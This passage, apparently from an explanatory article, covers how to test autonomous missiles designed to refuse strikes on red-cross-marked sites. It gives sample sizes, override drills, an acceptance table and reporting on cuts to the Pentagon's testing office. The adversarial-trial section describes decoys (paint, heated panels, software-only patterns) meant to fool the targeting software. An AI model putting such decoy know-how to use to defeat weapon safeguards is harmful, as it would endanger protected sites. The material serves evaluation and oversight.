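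Engineers can now simulate the missile's whole flight, including cases too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a train moving onto a bridge. The missile may recognise the train too late to steer clear. A longer-range camera or a closer safe area might fix that, but more training pictures would not. Engineers also need to check the simulation against real flights, since simulated smoke may be easier to see through than real smoke.

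**Live trials with decoys.** At an assumed $2 million per missile, 300 live shots would cost $600 million. Testers can carry the seeker under an aircraft for most approaches and save real missiles, with inert warheads, for a handful of complete flights. A separate team should play the enemy, using paint, sheets, heated panels and patterns that only software misreads. The 3/n rule does not apply to this team's trials, because an enemy picks the conditions in which the missile does worst. The testers should report which tricks worked, what they cost and how much the team knew about the software. Better training or another sensor may defeat a pattern, but a well-painted cross requires better reconnaissance before launch.

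Flying three missiles at each of 100 lawful targets gives 300 flights but only 100 separate scenes. If no missile refuses, the test supports an upper limit of about 3%, not 1%, on the rate of shared refusals, in which missiles refuse together. That limit should be stricter than the one for independent refusals, because shared refusals weaken a salvo much more. The manual also mentions differential testing, in which engineers compare similar programs and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. This method misses the worst case, in which two detectors make the same mistake, unless the testers know what is on each roof. Testers should also load a corrupted list of protected places, an expired signature and a wrong date. If every missile then refuses, the software needs a way to fall back on the last valid list.

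In override drills, officers should face a realistic mixture of right and wrong refusals, without being told which are which, and lose their radio link partway through. If they override right refusals, they should need fresh evidence or a second person before they can proceed. If they still override right refusals with that safeguard in place, the designers should remove the override. Officers may need a clearer display or more training if they never override wrong refusals.

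Each missile in service should transmit a short record before it crashes. If tests supported a false-refusal rate below 1% and investigators find 12 false refusals in the first 200 lawful attacks, a rate of 6%, something has changed since testing. Under the manual, testers should support a return to an earlier version or a "safer mode" when performance becomes a problem. The specification has to define the safer mode, which can differ between a cruise missile and a ship's gun. When a missile fails to refuse an attack it should have refused, it leaves no record of a detection, so investigators also have to check what the missiles hit.

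### Acceptance limits for a notional missile

The table gives illustrative limits for a cruise missile that checks a stored list before launch and scans for red crosses as it approaches. Officers can override it only before launch. The trials take place in clear daylight, except for the smoke, night and haze tests. Each building or scene counts once.

| Requirement | Test | The missile passes if |
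|---|---|---|
| Refuse when it detects an unexpected red cross | 29 marked buildings | It refuses all 29 (detection above 90%) |
| Attack lawful targets | 300 unmarked buildings | It refuses none (false refusals below 1%) |
| Do both in smoke, at night and in haze | Both tests again in each condition | It meets the same limits, or users may not fire it in that condition |
| Avoid shared refusal | 3,000 lawful scenes, each with three simulated missiles | No scene turns away all three (below 0.1%) |
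| Attack despite a false cross that planners have identified | 29 marked headquarters | It attacks all 29 (above 90%) |
| Resist software-only patterns | 29 new approaches to the enemy team's best pattern | None turns it away (below 10% for that pattern) |
| Come down safely after refusing | 29 simulated diversions and five live ones | It reaches the safe area every time |
| Keep right refusals in force | 26 right refusals mixed with 70 wrong ones | Officers override none of the 26 (below 11%) |

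The last row uses the earlier estimate that a single officer is good enough if they override fewer than about 11% of correct refusals. The first row's standard is rather lenient, since a missile that meets it might still miss nearly one red cross in ten. A ministry that wanted a 99% detection rate would need 299 marked buildings, which testers could probably photograph or build for much less than the cost of a lawsuit or a destroyed hospital.

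### Who would do the testing

The US armed services test their own weapons, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees that testing for the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*, 2025). He said a review had found redundant work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) puts the cut to DOT&E's budget at almost 80%.

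GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes on programs outside their expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports from the audit that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and that staffing had recovered only to 45 positions by September 2025. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in a year, though some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 the list covered just 15 of about 110 programs in a fast-track buying scheme.

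GAO identified a risk but did not report that a faulty weapon had reached troops. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the office's second opinions might suffer without any effect on safety. The office maintains in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to ensure adequate testing. The services' own checks may well be enough for an arming device they have tested for decades. A refusal function is newer, and a service that wants missiles quickly has an obvious reason to skip the smoke trials. GAO's audit also found a gap in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that would cut off an override.

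Outsiders can also see less of the results. In August, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that the office had put its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login for holders of a Pentagon access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is partly valid here, because a list of decoys that fool a missile would be very useful to an enemy. But the Pentagon could keep the decoy results secret and still publish the number of trials, the conditions and the pass marks.

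President Trump's June memorandum on military AI could lead to a common way of testing these weapons. The White House gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. White House officials will review the methods, which need not all become public. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It defines robustness as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions", which no fixed set of trials can fully establish. Standard methods would be especially useful for language models that review orders, because the 2024 manual excludes generative AI until procedures for testing it mature.

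The Pentagon wants autonomous weapons sooner. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to set up the new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review, it will develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and a joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The same organisation would therefore judge the weapons and put them into use. A Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

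The project's leaders promise to test weapons in use. In a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon expands, and that no system would be "declared ready on paper". The letter gave no date for operational testing to begin. Realistic exercises are a good way to find out whether soldiers can use a drone in mud and under jamming, but they test refusal poorly unless the organisers include targets the weapon should refuse to attack, such as hospitals.

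Suppose two drones are each ordered to attack 100 targets, two of which are secretly protected. The first has no refusal function and destroys all 100. The second refuses 90% of attacks on protected targets and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful attacks, so on average it destroys 97 lawful targets and 0.2 protected ones. The first drone wins by 100 to 97 if testers count every target destroyed, but the second wins by 93 to 58 if they award one point for each lawful target destroyed and deduct 20 for each protected one.
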